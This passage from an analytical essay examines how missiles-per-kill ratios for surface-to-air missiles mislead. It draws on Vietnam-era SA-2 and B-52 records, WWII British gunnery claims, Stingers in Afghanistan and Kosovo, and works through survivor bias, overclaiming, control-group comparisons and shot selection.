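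The estimate of 22 to 27 needs that kind of support. Adding the nine bombers at U-Tapao to the 15 shot down gives 24, which is within that range. But Drenkowski and Grau's night-by-night chronology mentions only five badly damaged B-52s, including the one hit by the gun. Adding the other four to the 15 would give 19, or 46 missiles per bomber. Drenkowski flew both B-52s and fighters in the war, and the article is scathing about the command that planned the raids. The charge that the official count leaves out scrapped aircraft is plausible, and the three official figures need explaining, but the number of aircraft left out is still unknown.

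Analysts judging how well the missile worked should include in the ratio a bomber that returned but was scrapped, because the missile reached its target and did irreparable damage. They might leave it out when judging the risk to aircrew, because its crew came home. Either count is possible if the record lists "shot down" and "damaged beyond repair" separately.

Distance to base can affect whether a hit aircraft is recorded as lost or damaged. A B-52 mission lasted four or five hours from U-Tapao in Thailand and 12 or 13 from Guam, so a bomber with a fuel leak had a better chance of landing if it could reach Thailand. If the attacker moves its bombers to a nearer base, fewer damaged ones will crash on the way home, and the number of missiles per kill will rise if only crashes are counted.

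### Batteries and aircrews that last

Survivor bias also affects the missile crews and the aircrews they fire at. Badly run missile batteries are probably easier to find and destroy, so after some months of attacks the remaining batteries will be better on average than the original ones, even if no crew has learned anything.

Suppose 20 batteries each fire 20 missiles a month. Ten are good and average one kill per 25 missiles, and ten are poor and average one per 100. Together they can expect 10 kills from 400 missiles, or 40 missiles per kill. Air attacks then destroy one good battery and six poor ones. The remaining 13 fire 260 missiles a month for 8 expected kills, so the ratio drops to 32.5 even though the missile, its radar and the aircraft's jammers have not changed.

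The analyst can detect this effect by following the same batteries through both periods. Before the attacks, the 13 survivors were already firing 260 missiles a month for 8 expected kills, so their ratio was 32.5 in both periods. If it had fallen, the analyst would have evidence of a real change, such as more practice or better equipment. This check is possible only if the record identifies the battery that fired each missile, which airmen counting missiles usually can't do.

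Aircrews change in the same way, with the opposite effect on the ratio. Suppose a missile has a 1 in 20 chance of downing a new pilot and a 1 in 100 chance of downing an experienced one. If half the missiles are fired at new pilots, the ratio is about 33 missiles per aircraft downed. If the surviving new pilots gain experience and only a fifth of the missiles are fired at newcomers, the ratio rises to about 56. An outside observer might credit the rise to a jamming pod introduced in the meantime. A month of heavy losses can lower the ratio again because the replacements are new, and so can a rule that sends crews home after a fixed number of missions.

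The number of missiles fired per aircraft downed can stay flat while the missile batteries and the pilots both improve. It can also rise or fall without either side introducing a new device.

### Kills that nobody could verify

The counts so far have come from the side that lost the aircraft. The most common problem with counts from the side that fired the missiles is that they include too many kills.

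British anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War used the term "rounds per bird" for the number of shells fired per aircraft shot down. According to Spartacus Educational's *Anti-Aircraft Weapons*, the heavy guns fired 260,000 rounds in September 1940 at an estimated 30,000 rounds per aircraft, or about nine aircraft shot down. The figure fell to 11,000 in October and 4,000 by January 1941. Spartacus Educational attributes the improvement to experience and to radar stations that tracked the bombers. The September figure includes shells fired with little prospect of a hit. General Pile, who commanded the guns, admitted that the guns were not effective but thought the noise "bucked people up tremendously".

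The physicist Patrick Blackett worked on these guns. He recalls in the preface to Blackett (1962), *Studies of War*, that he was responsible in turn for the operational research groups at Anti-Aircraft Command, Coastal Command and the Admiralty. According to an often-told story, coastal batteries seemed to need far fewer rounds per aircraft than inland ones. Blackett is said to have looked for a reason in the guns, the crews and the enemy's flying before he realised that the difference lay in how claims were checked. An inland battery's claim could be rejected if no wreck was found, but a coastal battery's claim couldn't be checked this way because the aircraft was presumed to have fallen into the sea.

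Suppose, with invented figures, that an inland and a coastal battery each fire 40,000 shells and shoot down 10 aircraft. Each honestly claims 20, because a bomber diving steeply to escape can look like one that is crashing. Searchers inland find 10 wrecks and reject the other 10 claims, so the inland battery's figure is 4,000 shells per aircraft. Searchers can't count wrecks in the sea this way, so all 20 coastal claims stand and the coastal battery's figure is 2,000. The coastal battery looks twice as efficient only because of its location, so commanders would have no reason to copy its methods.

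A rough correction multiplies the coastal claims by the share of inland claims that searchers confirmed. Half of the 20 coastal claims is 10, which returns the coastal figure to 4,000. This assumes that gunners on the coast exaggerate as much as gunners inland. They may exaggerate more, because they can't learn from false claims they never hear about.

Gunners can also claim fewer aircraft than they shot down. In January 1941, the Press Association's *Anti-Aircraft Guns* quoted an unnamed army official as saying that many destroyed enemy aircraft went unclaimed. One example might be a bomber that crashed far from the battery that hit it. The official also said gunners by then needed a third of the ammunition they had used early in the war. He was defending the guns in public, and he gave no figures for the unclaimed aircraft.

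The Stinger, an American heat-seeking, shoulder-fired missile, raised the same problem in Afghanistan. The United States began supplying it to Afghan rebels fighting Soviet forces in the autumn of 1986. The following January, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that rebel commanders in Peshawar, Pakistan, put its kill rate at 70 percent. That is about 1.4 missiles per kill, compared with 13.5 for the SA-7 in South Vietnam. The commanders were describing the first three months of use and had a strong interest in receiving more missiles.

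The history blog Weapons and Warfare gives a more precise version of the claim, reporting 269 kills in 340 engagements. It calls this roughly 70 percent, but 269 out of 340 is 79 percent. The number of kills is also suspicious, because the blog gives 269 as the total of all Soviet aircraft losses after September 1986. Both figures can be right only if Stingers shot down every one of those aircraft and none were lost to guns, other missiles or accidents. The rate is per engagement, so the rate per missile would be lower if gunners sometimes fired two missiles at one aircraft.

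A study summary reposted on a defence forum in *Stinger missiles in Afghanistan* (LETHALFORCE, 2011) gives a much lower estimate. It compares the number of Stingers supplied with the number of aircraft lost, and concludes that the success rate was in the 20 percent range at best and that less sophisticated weapons continued to down most of the aircraft. If other weapons did down most of the aircraft, Stingers downed at most 134 of the 269 lost, and their success rate over the 340 engagements was at most 39 percent.

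But counting missiles supplied is also biased, because forces don't fire everything they receive. If rebels receive 1,000 missiles, fire 400 and shoot down 100 aircraft, the rate is 10 percent per missile supplied and 25 percent per missile fired. The accuracy of the 20 percent estimate depends on how well it allows for missiles that were still in storage, lost or sold.

The political scientist Alan Kuperman challenged the Stinger's reputation in 1999. According to the summary on Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, he argued that the missile had an effect at first, but that within months Soviet forces had fitted flares, beacons and exhaust baffles and had begun flying at night and close to the ground. By 1988, he said, the rebels had almost stopped firing it. If so, a success rate for the whole war mostly reflects the early shots and overstates a gunner's chances by the end. The 70 percent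 figure could be accurate for the first few months but too high for 1988. Testing that figure would require matching the rebels' firing reports, by date and place, with Soviet records of each aircraft lost.

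## Isolating the effect of one countermeasure

Even a complete count of missiles and kills doesn't show why the ratio changed. To credit a change to a jamming pod, analysts have to estimate what would have happened to the same aircraft on the same flights without it. They can't observe that, so they compare the flights with those of other aircraft, or of the same aircraft at another time. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the two groups differ in ways other than the pod.

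### Comparing like with like

In the 1990s a planned jammer for the US Navy's F/A-18 fighter failed its operational tests, and the Navy needed a replacement. Kennedy, Patterson and Munshower (1997), in *F/A-18 Electronic Warfare Suite Cost and Operational Effectiveness Analysis Methodology*, describe how analysts compared the candidates. For each type of missile they estimated the kill probability without countermeasures, and then the percentage d by which a device reduces it:

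P(with device) = P(without device) × (1 - d/100)

They calculated the reduction separately for the chance that a missile reaches the last few seconds before its closest approach and the chance that it then destroys the aircraft. If these chances are 80 and 50 percent, a missile has a 40 percent chance of shooting down an undefended aircraft. A jammer that cuts the first chance by 75 percent, to 20 percent, without changing the second lowers the total to 10 percent. The reduction also varies with the missile site's distance and direction, because jamming is stronger at some angles than at others.

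The analysts then simulated missions until each option achieved the same objective, such as destroying a set share of the targets, and compared the aircraft lost along the way. Comparing losses for the same objective matters for the Vietnam pods, which let pilots bomb from higher up but somewhat less accurately. If a device cuts losses from four to two per 1,000 sorties but crews need 2,000 sorties instead of 1,000 to destroy the target, they still lose four aircraft.

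A matched comparison estimates a device's effect by comparing flights on record that differ in little else. According to Nalty, the Air Force's 1966 trial of the pods produced one by accident. On 8 October, four F-105 fighter-bombers attacked an oil depot south of Hanoi. One was a last-minute replacement without a pod, and the leader's two pods stopped working near the target. Both aircraft met intense fire from radar-controlled guns. Shell fragments punched holes in the leader's aircraft, and he had to dive away from a missile. The other two pilots switched on their pods and met only light to moderate fire.

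Mechanical failure determined which aircraft lacked jamming, so pilot skill and choice of target can't easily explain the difference. But this was only one flight, and it had split into two pairs before the pods failed. Another flight that day had four working pods and saw no missiles or shell bursts. It also attacked from 12,000 to 16,000 feet, while the first flight approached at 4,500, so its height may have protected it as much as its pods did.

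Where no close matches exist, analysts can compare the change in the protected group with the change in a control group that never received the device. They calculate

effect = (risk after / risk before, with the device) ÷ (risk after / risk before, control group).

If losses fall from 4 to 2 per 1,000 sorties in the protected group and from 4 to 3 in the control group over the same months, something other than the device was making flying safer for both groups. The device's effect is (2/4) / (3/4) = 0.67, a reduction of a third rather than the apparent half. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the device, and that protecting one group did not change the danger to the other.

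### The pods of 1967

The Air Force put its pods into service in January 1967, and the Navy did not adopt them. Werrell reports that in the first nine months of that year, the Air Force's pod-equipped units lost five aircraft in Route Package VI, the most heavily defended area, around Hanoi and Haiphong, while the Navy lost about 20 there. Missiles caused half of the Navy's losses in the area and about 16 percent of the Air Force's, down from half the year before.

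These figures are inconsistent as written, because 16 percent of five aircraft is less than one. They make sense if the five were the Air Force's losses to missiles alone, which would put its total losses at about 31. If the Navy's 20 were also missile losses, it lost about 40 aircraft in total.

The comparison also lacks the number of sorties each service flew in the area. If the numbers were equal, a missile was a quarter as likely to down an Air Force aircraft as a Navy one on any given flight, with a 95 percent range of 7 to 69 percent. If the Navy flew twice as many sorties as the Air Force, the estimate rises to half as likely, and the range includes equal risk. If it flew four times as many, the estimated risk is the same for both services.

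Losses to guns and fighters are a rough measure of how often each service flew into danger. On the reading above, these losses came to about 26 Air Force aircraft and 20 Navy aircraft, which suggests that the Air Force was exposed at least as often. The measure is imperfect because the pods affected these losses too. They let aircraft fly above the reach of the lighter guns, but they required tight formations, which were easier for fighters to attack.

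The Air Force and the Navy also attacked different targets. Planners had given the Air Force the western part of Route Package VI, which included Hanoi, and the Navy the eastern part, which included Haiphong. The services therefore faced different missile batteries and approached from different directions.

Accounts also conflict over what the Navy's aircraft carried. Werrell describes the ALQ-51 as a pod that the Navy tested in 1966, but then says that the Navy did without pods. Nalty describes it as a jammer that was built into the fuselage of some Navy attack aircraft and sent the radar a false position. Navy pilots reported success with it as early as September 1965. Nalty's description would explain how the Navy could have jammers but no pods.

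The comparison is therefore between two kinds of jamming for at least some of the aircraft. The Air Force had given up the ALQ-51, a false-echo device, because it drew so much fire. The gap between the services overstates what the pods achieved if the ALQ-51 also drew more fire at Navy aircraft, and understates it if the ALQ-51 protected them.

The Navy is still useful as a control group. If missile crews had simply become less accurate in 1967, the missiles' share of Navy losses should have fallen along with the Air Force's. But crews who found aircraft carrying jamming pods hard to hit may have saved their missiles for the Navy, which would widen the gap between the two services and make the pods look more effective than they were.

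Comparisons within the Air Force avoid the differences between services but bring in differences between years. Nalty reports that the loss rate in one region was four times as high before the pods became standard as afterwards, and calls this "far from conclusive" because targets, weather, numbers and experience had also changed. He also gives missiles per kill for April to October in three years:

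| April to October | Missiles per kill | Aircraft counted as kills |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 37 (548 missiles, 15 aircraft) | None had pods |
| 1967 | about 83 | Aircraft with pods |
| 1972 | 65 (2,661 missiles, 41 aircraft) | Aircraft with pods |

The pods seem to have made aircraft 2.2 or 1.8 times as hard to shoot down, depending on which later year we use for the comparison. The 1972 figure is the number of all missiles airmen saw divided by the number of podded aircraft lost, so it is too high if missile crews fired some of those missiles at aircraft without pods.

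The Air Force had a better control group in its own squadrons. Its F-105s could carry two pods from the start, but its F-4s had room for only one, which was marginally effective at best, until technicians modified them in mid-1967. An analyst with monthly losses and sorties for each type could compare the change in the F-4's risk from missiles after the modification with the change in the F-105's over the same months. Shifts in weather or in the missile crews' skill should affect both aircraft.

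### Losses inside and outside the chaff corridors

In 1972, F-4s began laying corridors of chaff for the strike aircraft to fly through. Werrell cites General Momyer's observation that only one of seven losses to missiles in Linebacker I occurred inside a corridor. That sounds like strong protection, but it depends on how many flights were inside a corridor. Let s be the share of losses inside and f the share of flights inside. The risk inside, relative to the risk outside, is

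[s / (1 - s)] × [(1 - f) / f].

With s at one seventh, the answer runs from harmful to almost perfect:

| Share of flights inside a corridor | Risk inside, relative to outside |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.5 times as high |
| One seventh | The same |
| Half | One sixth |
| Four fifths | One twenty-fourth |

The small number of losses adds to the uncertainty. If Momyer meant seven aircraft, and half of all flights were inside the corridors, there would be a 6 percent chance that at most one of the seven was lost inside them even if the corridors had no effect. He may instead have meant a proportion or only some of the losses, since Werrell counts 46 aircraft downed by SA-2s in the campaign.

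For the same reason, the losses of 20 December 1972 are only weak evidence that chaff worked. All six bombers lost that night were outside the chaff, but so were 23 of the 27 groups that planners meant to protect. If chaff made no difference, the chance that all six losses would fall outside it is (23/27)^6, or 38 percent.

A study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, summarised by Nalty, measured how many of the missiles that missed had passed within 200 feet of their target. That distance is about the limit of the SA-2's lethal radius, so such a miss was nearly a kill. Of the missiles that missed, 22.5 percent of those fired at aircraft outside the chaff came that close, compared with 6.5 percent of those fired at aircraft inside a corridor. These figures are better evidence that corridors worked because, as shares of the missiles that missed, they don't depend on how many flights used the corridors.

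But the aircraft outside the corridors included the F-4s that laid the chaff. These flew ahead of the strike, slowed by their load, and the chaff spreading behind them showed where they were. Any that missiles downed would count as losses outside the corridor and make the corridor look more effective. To measure how well chaff protected bombing aircraft, analysts would have to leave out the chaff layers and compare bombing aircraft inside the corridors with those that missed them, for instance because the wind had shifted.

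Seventh Air Force staff tried to isolate the effect of chaff by comparing two periods. From August through December 1967, 983 missiles downed 17 Air Force aircraft, or 58 missiles per kill. From April through August 1972, 1,325 missiles downed 13, or 102 per kill. The staff called chaff the "only major change" between the periods and concluded that it was the most successful countermeasure. The Air Force's Electronic Warfare Center warned against such reasoning. By 1972 the Air Force also had newer pods that could jam the missile's beacon, and guided bombs that allowed it to send fewer aircraft against each target.

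The choice of 1967 months probably also made chaff look more effective than it was. Those months include the four days in November when missiles downed eight aircraft despite the pods. If all eight were Air Force losses, nearly half of the 17 came in those four days. A comparison that starts from an unusually bad period will tend to show an improvement even if chaff had no effect.

### Two models of bomber over Hanoi

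In the first three nights of the December raids, 4.9 percent of B-52G sorties ended in a loss, compared with 1.6 percent of B-52D sorties. Werrell counts five Gs among the nine bombers lost, but Nalty lists six, which fits Werrell's own rates better. Nine losses at Werrell's combined rate of 3 percent imply about 300 sorties. At his separate rates for the two models, six Gs and three Ds imply about 310 sorties, while five Gs and four Ds imply about 350.

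About 10 percent of the missiles fired at the Gs hit, compared with 3 percent for the Ds. The ratio between these percentages, a little over three, matches the ratio between the loss rates. The percentages can't refer to every missile fired, because missiles destroyed 15 bombers and damaged nine in the whole campaign, and 24 hits from the 882 missiles in Nalty's count is less than 3 percent. They may cover only missiles that seemed to be tracking a particular bomber.

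Jamming equipment appears to explain most of the gap in loss rates between the B-52G and the B-52D. Of the 98 B-52Gs on Guam, 41 carried the older, weaker ALT-6 jammer, and the other 57 had the newer ALT-22, as did the Ds. Nalty reports that five of the six Gs lost on those nights carried the ALT-6. Both groups of Gs flew from the same base on the same nights. If they also flew equally often, about 10 percent of sorties with the older jammer ended in a loss, compared with 1.4 percent of those with the newer one, close to the Ds' rate of 1.6 percent.

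If the jammer made no difference, the chance of at least five of the six losses falling among the 41 aircraft with the ALT-6 would be about 4.5 percent. That is fairly good evidence of a difference, given so few losses, but it would be weaker if planners had sent the ALT-6 aircraft to the more dangerous targets.

The Air Force then kept bombers with the ALT-6 away from the most heavily defended targets, so the remaining nights don't offer a fair comparison. After 20 December the Ds flew roughly 310 sorties and lost six bombers, while the Gs flew roughly 100 and lost none. Those nights alone would make the G look like the safer aircraft. Over the whole campaign the loss rates were 2.7 percent for the Gs and 1.8 percent for the Ds, a much smaller gap than at first, because commanders had acted on what they learned.

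Both models were most vulnerable in the steep turn after bombing, when their jamming was weakest. All three bombers lost on 18 December were hit in that turn. Since both models made the turn, it can't by itself explain why the Gs fared worse, though it may have left aircraft with weak jammers more exposed than those with strong ones.

All three bombers also came from groups that had not been jamming the missile's beacon. For the raid of 21 December, planners switched one more jammer in each bomber to the beacon. The analysis of the first night's losses seemed to support this change, but whether it did depends on how many of the surviving groups had also not jammed the beacon. Later tests in Florida indicated that the B-52's antennas were poorly suited to beacon jamming, and by 26 December the crews had switched the extra jammer back.

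Other changes took effect on 21 December as well. Most bombers stopped making the sharp turn, the groups flew closer together, and only B-52Ds took part. Bomber losses fell from 3 percent of sorties to about 1.4 percent over the remaining nights, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Missiles may not even have become less effective, since the defenders fired 63 per bomber downed on the first three nights and about 53 on the later ones, when they had fewer to fire.

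### The T8209 radar and the life of an advantage

By that December, the North Vietnamese had begun guiding SA-2s with a radar meant for anti-aircraft guns, which the Americans labelled T8209. It transmitted in a different frequency band from Fan Song, the radar the bombers were jamming most heavily. According to Werrell, the Americans had no equipment to warn crews of T8209 or to jam it.

Nalty's account suggests this was true only at first. By 26 December, the bombers' electronic warfare officers had orders to switch on a jammer designed for use against fighters' radars whenever they detected the T8209, and Nalty says the jamming had some effect. A version of the Shrike missile that could home on the new radar arrived on 27 December.

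The T8209 probably doesn't explain the difference between the two bomber models, because neither was ready for it. But it does affect any judgment of the jammers. Suppose a jammer cuts the risk from Fan Song by 75 percent and does nothing against the T8209. If Fan Song guides every missile, the measured reduction is 75 percent. If the T8209 guides half of them, the reduction drops to 37.5 percent, although the jammer works as well as before. Unless the record names the guiding radar, analysts can't tell whether the jammer is failing or the enemy has switched to a radar it doesn't affect.

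The example also shows how to measure how long an advantage lasts. For each month after a device enters service, analysts can divide the risk to aircraft with it by the risk to aircraft without it. If the ratio starts at 0.25, the device prevents 75 percent of losses. When the ratio reaches 0.625, the device prevents 37.5 percent, half its original effect. The date this happens is more useful than an average over the war, because planners can use it to judge how soon they will need a replacement.

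Once every aircraft has the device, there is no comparison group. Aircraft whose pods failed could partly serve as one, if crews report every failure whether or not they are hit. Otherwise analysts can only use dates to estimate how long the advantage lasted. The pods became standard early in 1967, about ten months before the bad week in November. The Americans had a partial countermeasure to the T8209 radar eight or nine days into the December raids. By then 11 of the 15 bombers lost in the raids had gone down, though it is uncertain how many were hit by missiles that the new radar guided. If a war ends while a device is still working, its record gives only a minimum for how long the advantage would have lasted.

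### The falling success of the Shrike

The same difficulties arise when an American weapon becomes less effective. Werrell writes that the Shrike's kill rate fell from 28 percent of launches in 1966 to 18 percent in the first quarter of 1967. He links the decline partly to North Vietnamese crews who limited their transmissions and coordinated several radars. If so, switching off the radar was an effective countermeasure.

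Chance could account for a drop of this size if there were few launches. With 100 launches in each period and no real change, a gap of ten percentage points or more would appear about one time in eleven.

It is also unclear what counted as a kill. Nalty reports that intelligence analysts could confirm only one hit from the first 107 Shrikes launched over North Vietnam, and that the Air Force's Security Service put the kill probability of anti-radar missiles at 5 percent. The 28 percent may therefore include radars that merely stopped transmitting. The first Shrike vanished into haze, and the only sign of its effect was that the radar stopped transmitting. If that counted as a kill, a crew that switched off its radar in time and survived would have raised the Shrike's success rate. A stricter definition in 1967 could then have produced the fall even if neither side changed what it did.

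The Americans' own pods may also have lowered the Shrike's success rate. They became standard in the same quarter that the rate fell, and Nalty notes that they made the missile's homing device less accurate. Crews tried to launch before switching the pods on, but some may not have managed to. Comparing the success rates of launches made with the pod on and with it off would test this explanation.

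The Shrike in turn helped the pods. Crews launched 35 Shrikes over southern North Vietnam from April through June 1968, and the missiles did no visible damage. But radar operators responded by transmitting briefly and irregularly, which made it harder for their radars to overcome American jamming. Some of the protection that airmen credited to the pods therefore came from the Shrikes.

To measure how pods and Shrike-carrying escorts worked together, analysts would need the risk to aircraft with neither, with each alone, and with both. Suppose missiles downed 4 aircraft per 1,000 sorties with neither, 2 with pods alone, 3 with escorts alone, and 1 with both. The pods would halve the risk to aircraft without escorts and cut it by two thirds for aircraft with them, so a single percentage for the pods' effect would not be right for both groups.

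## When either side changes its tactics

Missile crews choose which aircraft to fire at, and pilots choose their altitude and route. Either side can change its choices overnight without new equipment. The number of missiles fired per aircraft downed may then fall while the defenders are doing worse, or rise while they are doing better.

### Firing only at the good chances

Suppose 100 aircraft fly within range of a battery in a week. Twenty fly straight and at a convenient distance, and a missile has a 20 percent chance of downing each one. The other 80 are harder to hit, and the chance is 2 percent. A crew that fires one missile at every aircraft can expect 20 × 0.20 + 80 × 0.02 = 5.6 kills, or about 18 missiles per kill.

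The attackers then fit a jammer that halves each of these chances. If the crew still fires at everything, it can expect 2.8 kills and the ratio doubles to about 36, a correct sign that the jammer works. But if the crew fires only when the chance of a kill is good, it downs two aircraft with 20 missiles, a ratio of 10.

| What the crew does | Missiles fired | Aircraft downed | Missiles per kill |
|---|---|---|---|
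| No jammer, fires at everything | 100 | 5.6 | 18 |
| Jammer, fires at everything | 100 | 2.8 | 36 |
| Jammer, fires only at good chances | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Jammer, fires at everything plus 200 very poor chances | 300 | 3.8 | 79 |

A missile is half as likely to hit any given aircraft as before, and the attackers lose two aircraft a week instead of between five and six. Anyone who saw only the ratio drop from 18 to 10 would wrongly conclude that the missile had overcome the jammer.

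The jammer can cause this change even if the crew never alters its rule for firing. Suppose the commander thinks one aircraft is worth 60 missiles, so the crew fires whenever the chance of a kill is above 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percent. Without the jammer, poor shots have a 2 percent chance of a kill, and the crew takes them. The jammer lowers that chance to 1 percent, so the crew no longer fires.

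The last row of the table shows the reverse case. After a large delivery of missiles, the crew that had been firing 20 a week starts taking the poor chances too, along with 200 very poor ones at half a percent each. The attackers now lose almost twice as many aircraft, but the ratio rises from 10 to 79, which would usually be read as a collapse in the missile's effectiveness.

Holding fire can still be the better policy for the defenders. With the 80 missiles saved, the crew could fire at the good chances for four more weeks and bring down eight more aircraft. The 100 missiles would then down ten aircraft over five weeks instead of 2.8 in one. Whether this is better depends on how much damage the bombers do in the meantime and whether the war lasts that long.

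Counting the aircraft that flew within range, as well as the missiles, exposes the problem. In the model, aircraft lost per 100 in range fall from 5.6 to 2.8 to 2, which ranks the three cases correctly. The attackers can usually do this count better, because they know their own routes and roughly where the batteries are.

### What the North Vietnamese crews changed

The first years over North Vietnam resemble the case in which crews fire many shots that are unlikely to hit. In 1965 crews fired 194 missiles and downed 11 aircraft. In 1967, on the most likely reading of the figures, they fired 3,202 and downed 56. Missiles per kill and aircraft lost both rose. The additional 3,008 missiles brought down 45 more aircraft, or about 67 missiles for each. Part of the rise in the ratio must be due to jamming pods and evasive flying, but crews with plenty of missiles could also take worse shots. Werrell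 reports that the number of missile battalions grew from one in 1965 to 30 in 1967, and that launches peaked at between 590 and 740 in October 1967.

Crews also changed how they aimed. According to Werrell, firing along the direction of the jamming was much less accurate than the normal method. In the model's terms, crews who fired this way took shots with poorer chances instead of holding fire. Optical aiming worked only in clear weather, so crews who used it gave up some shots but aimed the rest better. On a clear day, however, pilots could also see the SA-2 coming.

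Crews also cut down their radar transmissions. Werrell writes that during the B-52 raids of December 1972, operators guided missiles by radar for only the last five to ten seconds before interception, which gave the bombers' jammer operators and the aircraft hunting the radars very little signal to act on. In a report translated by Drenkowski and Grau, Colonel-General Anatoliy Khyupenen, who directed the Soviet air defence advisers in Hanoi, describes crews who switched the radar on for five to seven seconds before launch to look at the jamming, launched with it off, and switched it on again 15 to 18 seconds before the missile arrived. According to Khyupenen, a Shrike could not lock on to a radar that transmitted for less than 15 to 20 seconds, and the one battalion that a Shrike knocked out had transmitted for 80 seconds. Some crews never switched the radar on at all, so they couldn't pick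 out a bomber through the jamming or take over the guidance by hand.

Missile crews also had good chances to hit B-52s during their steep turn after bombing. The bombers all turned in the same area, so the crews fired salvos there without needing any new device.

Khyupenen's figures for the December raids show that shot selection can greatly affect the number of missiles fired per aircraft downed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of false claims. He counts 135 engagements against B-52s, which used 244 missiles and destroyed 31 bombers.

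| Missiles fired in the engagement | Engagements | B-52s claimed | Claimed success per engagement | Missiles per claimed kill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 31 | 4 | 13% | 7.8 |
| Two | 99 | 23 | 23% | 8.6 |
| Three | 5 | 4 | 80% | 3.8 |

He concludes that three missiles worked best. If each missile had an independent 13 percent chance, two would succeed 24 percent of the time, almost exactly what he reports. Three would succeed 34 percent of the time, far below the 80 percent he reports. With only five such engagements the difference could be luck, though a result that good would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. The crews may also have fired three missiles when conditions were favourable, in which case the higher success rate reflects their choice of target rather than the third missile. And since the Americans acknowledged losing 15 B-52s, at least half the claimed kills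 are doubtful.

Against fighters and attack aircraft, Khyupenen reports a much better 3.3 missiles per kill, with 23 aircraft claimed in 46 engagements. He credits shot selection, since crews fired when jamming was weak or moderate and three quarters of their targets were not manoeuvring. Firing from behind at aircraft that had passed the battery and stopped dodging, they claimed eight in 11 attempts. In six such attempts against B-52s, which dropped chaff behind them, they claimed none. But Werrell counts only three aircraft other than B-52s lost to missiles in the whole campaign. On that count, crews fired roughly 76 missiles for three kills, or about 25 per kill, and most of their apparent success came from overclaiming rather than careful firing.

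The two sides agree more closely on the trend. Khyupenen gives over 19 missiles per bomber in the first two days and 6.6 afterwards, and credits the improvement to experience. Nalty's American counts give 115 for the first two nights and 45 for the rest. Both ratios fell by a factor of between two and three, although the American ones are about six times as high. But the size of the improvement depends on where the periods are divided. Moving the third night, when six bombers fell, into the first period leaves only the small drop already noted in the American figures, from 63 to 53.

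Khyupenen also lists shots that crews never took. On 26 December they mistook two groups of B-52s for F-4s and let them pass, and several battalions fired once when they had the missiles and time to fire three times. The defenders shot down fewer aircraft because of these lapses, but the lapses had no effect on missiles per kill.

### Where the missiles made aircraft fly

Pilots adapted mainly by changing altitude. The SA-2 made medium and high altitudes unsafe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Crucible of Vietnam* (2013), and pilots who flew low to escape it came within range of the guns. Merrill McPeak, who flew in Vietnam and later commanded the Air Force, thought the compromises needed to cope with missiles made aircraft more vulnerable to guns and fighters.

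Loss tables record what hit each aircraft, so they leave out the losses and effort that came from avoiding missiles. Guns account for 72 percent of American aircraft lost over North Vietnam and missiles for 19 percent. Kopp (2010), in *Surface to Air Missile Effectiveness in Past Conflicts*, argues that such a count is a poor measure, and that missiles were the most effective part of the North Vietnamese defence once these indirect effects are included.

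In a made-up example, pilots facing no missiles fly high and lose one aircraft per 1,000 sorties to guns. Once the enemy has missiles, flying high would lose them six more, so they fly low, where they lose 4 per 1,000 sorties to guns and 0.5 to missiles. Total losses have risen from 1 to 4.5 per 1,000 sorties. The missile caused all of that increase, but only 0.5 is recorded as missile losses. If crews fire 30 missiles per 1,000 sorties in either case, they fire 5 per aircraft downed when pilots fly high and 60 when pilots fly low, so the missile looks less effective even though it has forced pilots down to where guns shoot down more of them.

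How far this applies to Vietnam is uncertain. Nobody knows how many of the aircraft lost to guns would have flown higher without the SA-2, and Kopp concedes that the data are thin. American pilots were also flying low before the first missile was fired, because they had trained to deliver nuclear weapons that way. Gun losses then pushed them up to 15,000 to 20,000 feet, and by one estimate that Werrell cites, bombing errors grew from under 300 feet to over 500. Missiles made those altitudes more dangerous, but the pods later allowed fighters to operate between 10,000 and 17,000 feet.

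Attacks on the missile sites also caused losses that no missiles-per-aircraft ratio includes. On 27 July 1965, three days after the first SA-2 kill, 46 fighter-bombers attacked two sites. Guns shot down three, and two more collided. According to the Central Intelligence Agency, the attackers had hit the wrong targets.

The missile threat also pushed jamming aircraft farther away. The EB-66 carried powerful jammers and orbited some distance from the defences. When the North Vietnamese moved their batteries forward and sent fighters after it, the Air Force pulled it back over Laos and the Gulf of Tonkin, where its jamming was weaker. A battery could thus improve its chances of hitting other aircraft by threatening the EB-66, even without firing at it.

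### Kosovo, 1999

Tactics affected the ratio most in Kosovo. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999 to force the Serbian army out of the province. Werrell writes that the Serbs fired nearly 850 surface-to-air missiles and downed two piloted aircraft, an F-117 stealth bomber and an F-16. That is nearly 425 missiles per kill, about seven times the figure for the Linebacker campaigns.

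Because there were only two kills, the 95 percent range is wide, from about 120 to 3,500 missiles per kill. The number of launches is also uncertain. *Echoes From Allied Force*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Defense Department figures showing that pilots saw nearly 700 firings, which would give about 350 missiles per kill. NATO also lost 15 or 25 drones, depending on the account. If missiles had downed all of them, the ratio would be between 31 and 50, but Werrell doesn't say what brought them down.

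The pooled figure also combines units with very different results. The Serbs had three SA-2 battalions, 16 SA-3 battalions and about 25 batteries of the mobile SA-6, according to a summary published by DVIDS, the American military's media service. The SA-6 batteries fired more than any others and moved after each launch, but Air Force Materiel Command reports that they were credited with no kills. Kopp attributes both kills to one SA-3 battery under Lieutenant Colonel Zoltan Dani, who had drilled his crew in a simulator for weeks, moved the battery as often as he could and used his radar as little as possible.

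Many of the missiles had little chance of hitting anything because crews often launched them without guidance, sometimes dozens at a time, to stay safe from anti-radar missiles. Lambeth (2002), in *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge*, a study of the effort to suppress the Serb defences, estimates that perhaps a third of the launches were guided. About 280 guided missiles for two aircraft would be 140 per kill. Early reports understated the guided share because ten pilots might see missiles fly past harmlessly for every one who knew that a missile was following him. Pilots being followed had to dump their fuel tanks, release chaff and turn hard. The Serbs also often waited to fire at the last aircraft of a formation on its way home, when it was low on fuel and might have no escort.

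The Serbs were this cautious because of the HARM, an American missile that homes on radar transmissions. In Iraq in 1991, American and allied crews fired more than 500 HARMs on the first day, and by the sixth day Iraqi radar transmissions had dropped by 95 percent. The Serbs dispersed many of their batteries before the first raid and left most radars off. They also linked their radars by buried cable, so a battery could follow aircraft tracked by a radar elsewhere in the country.

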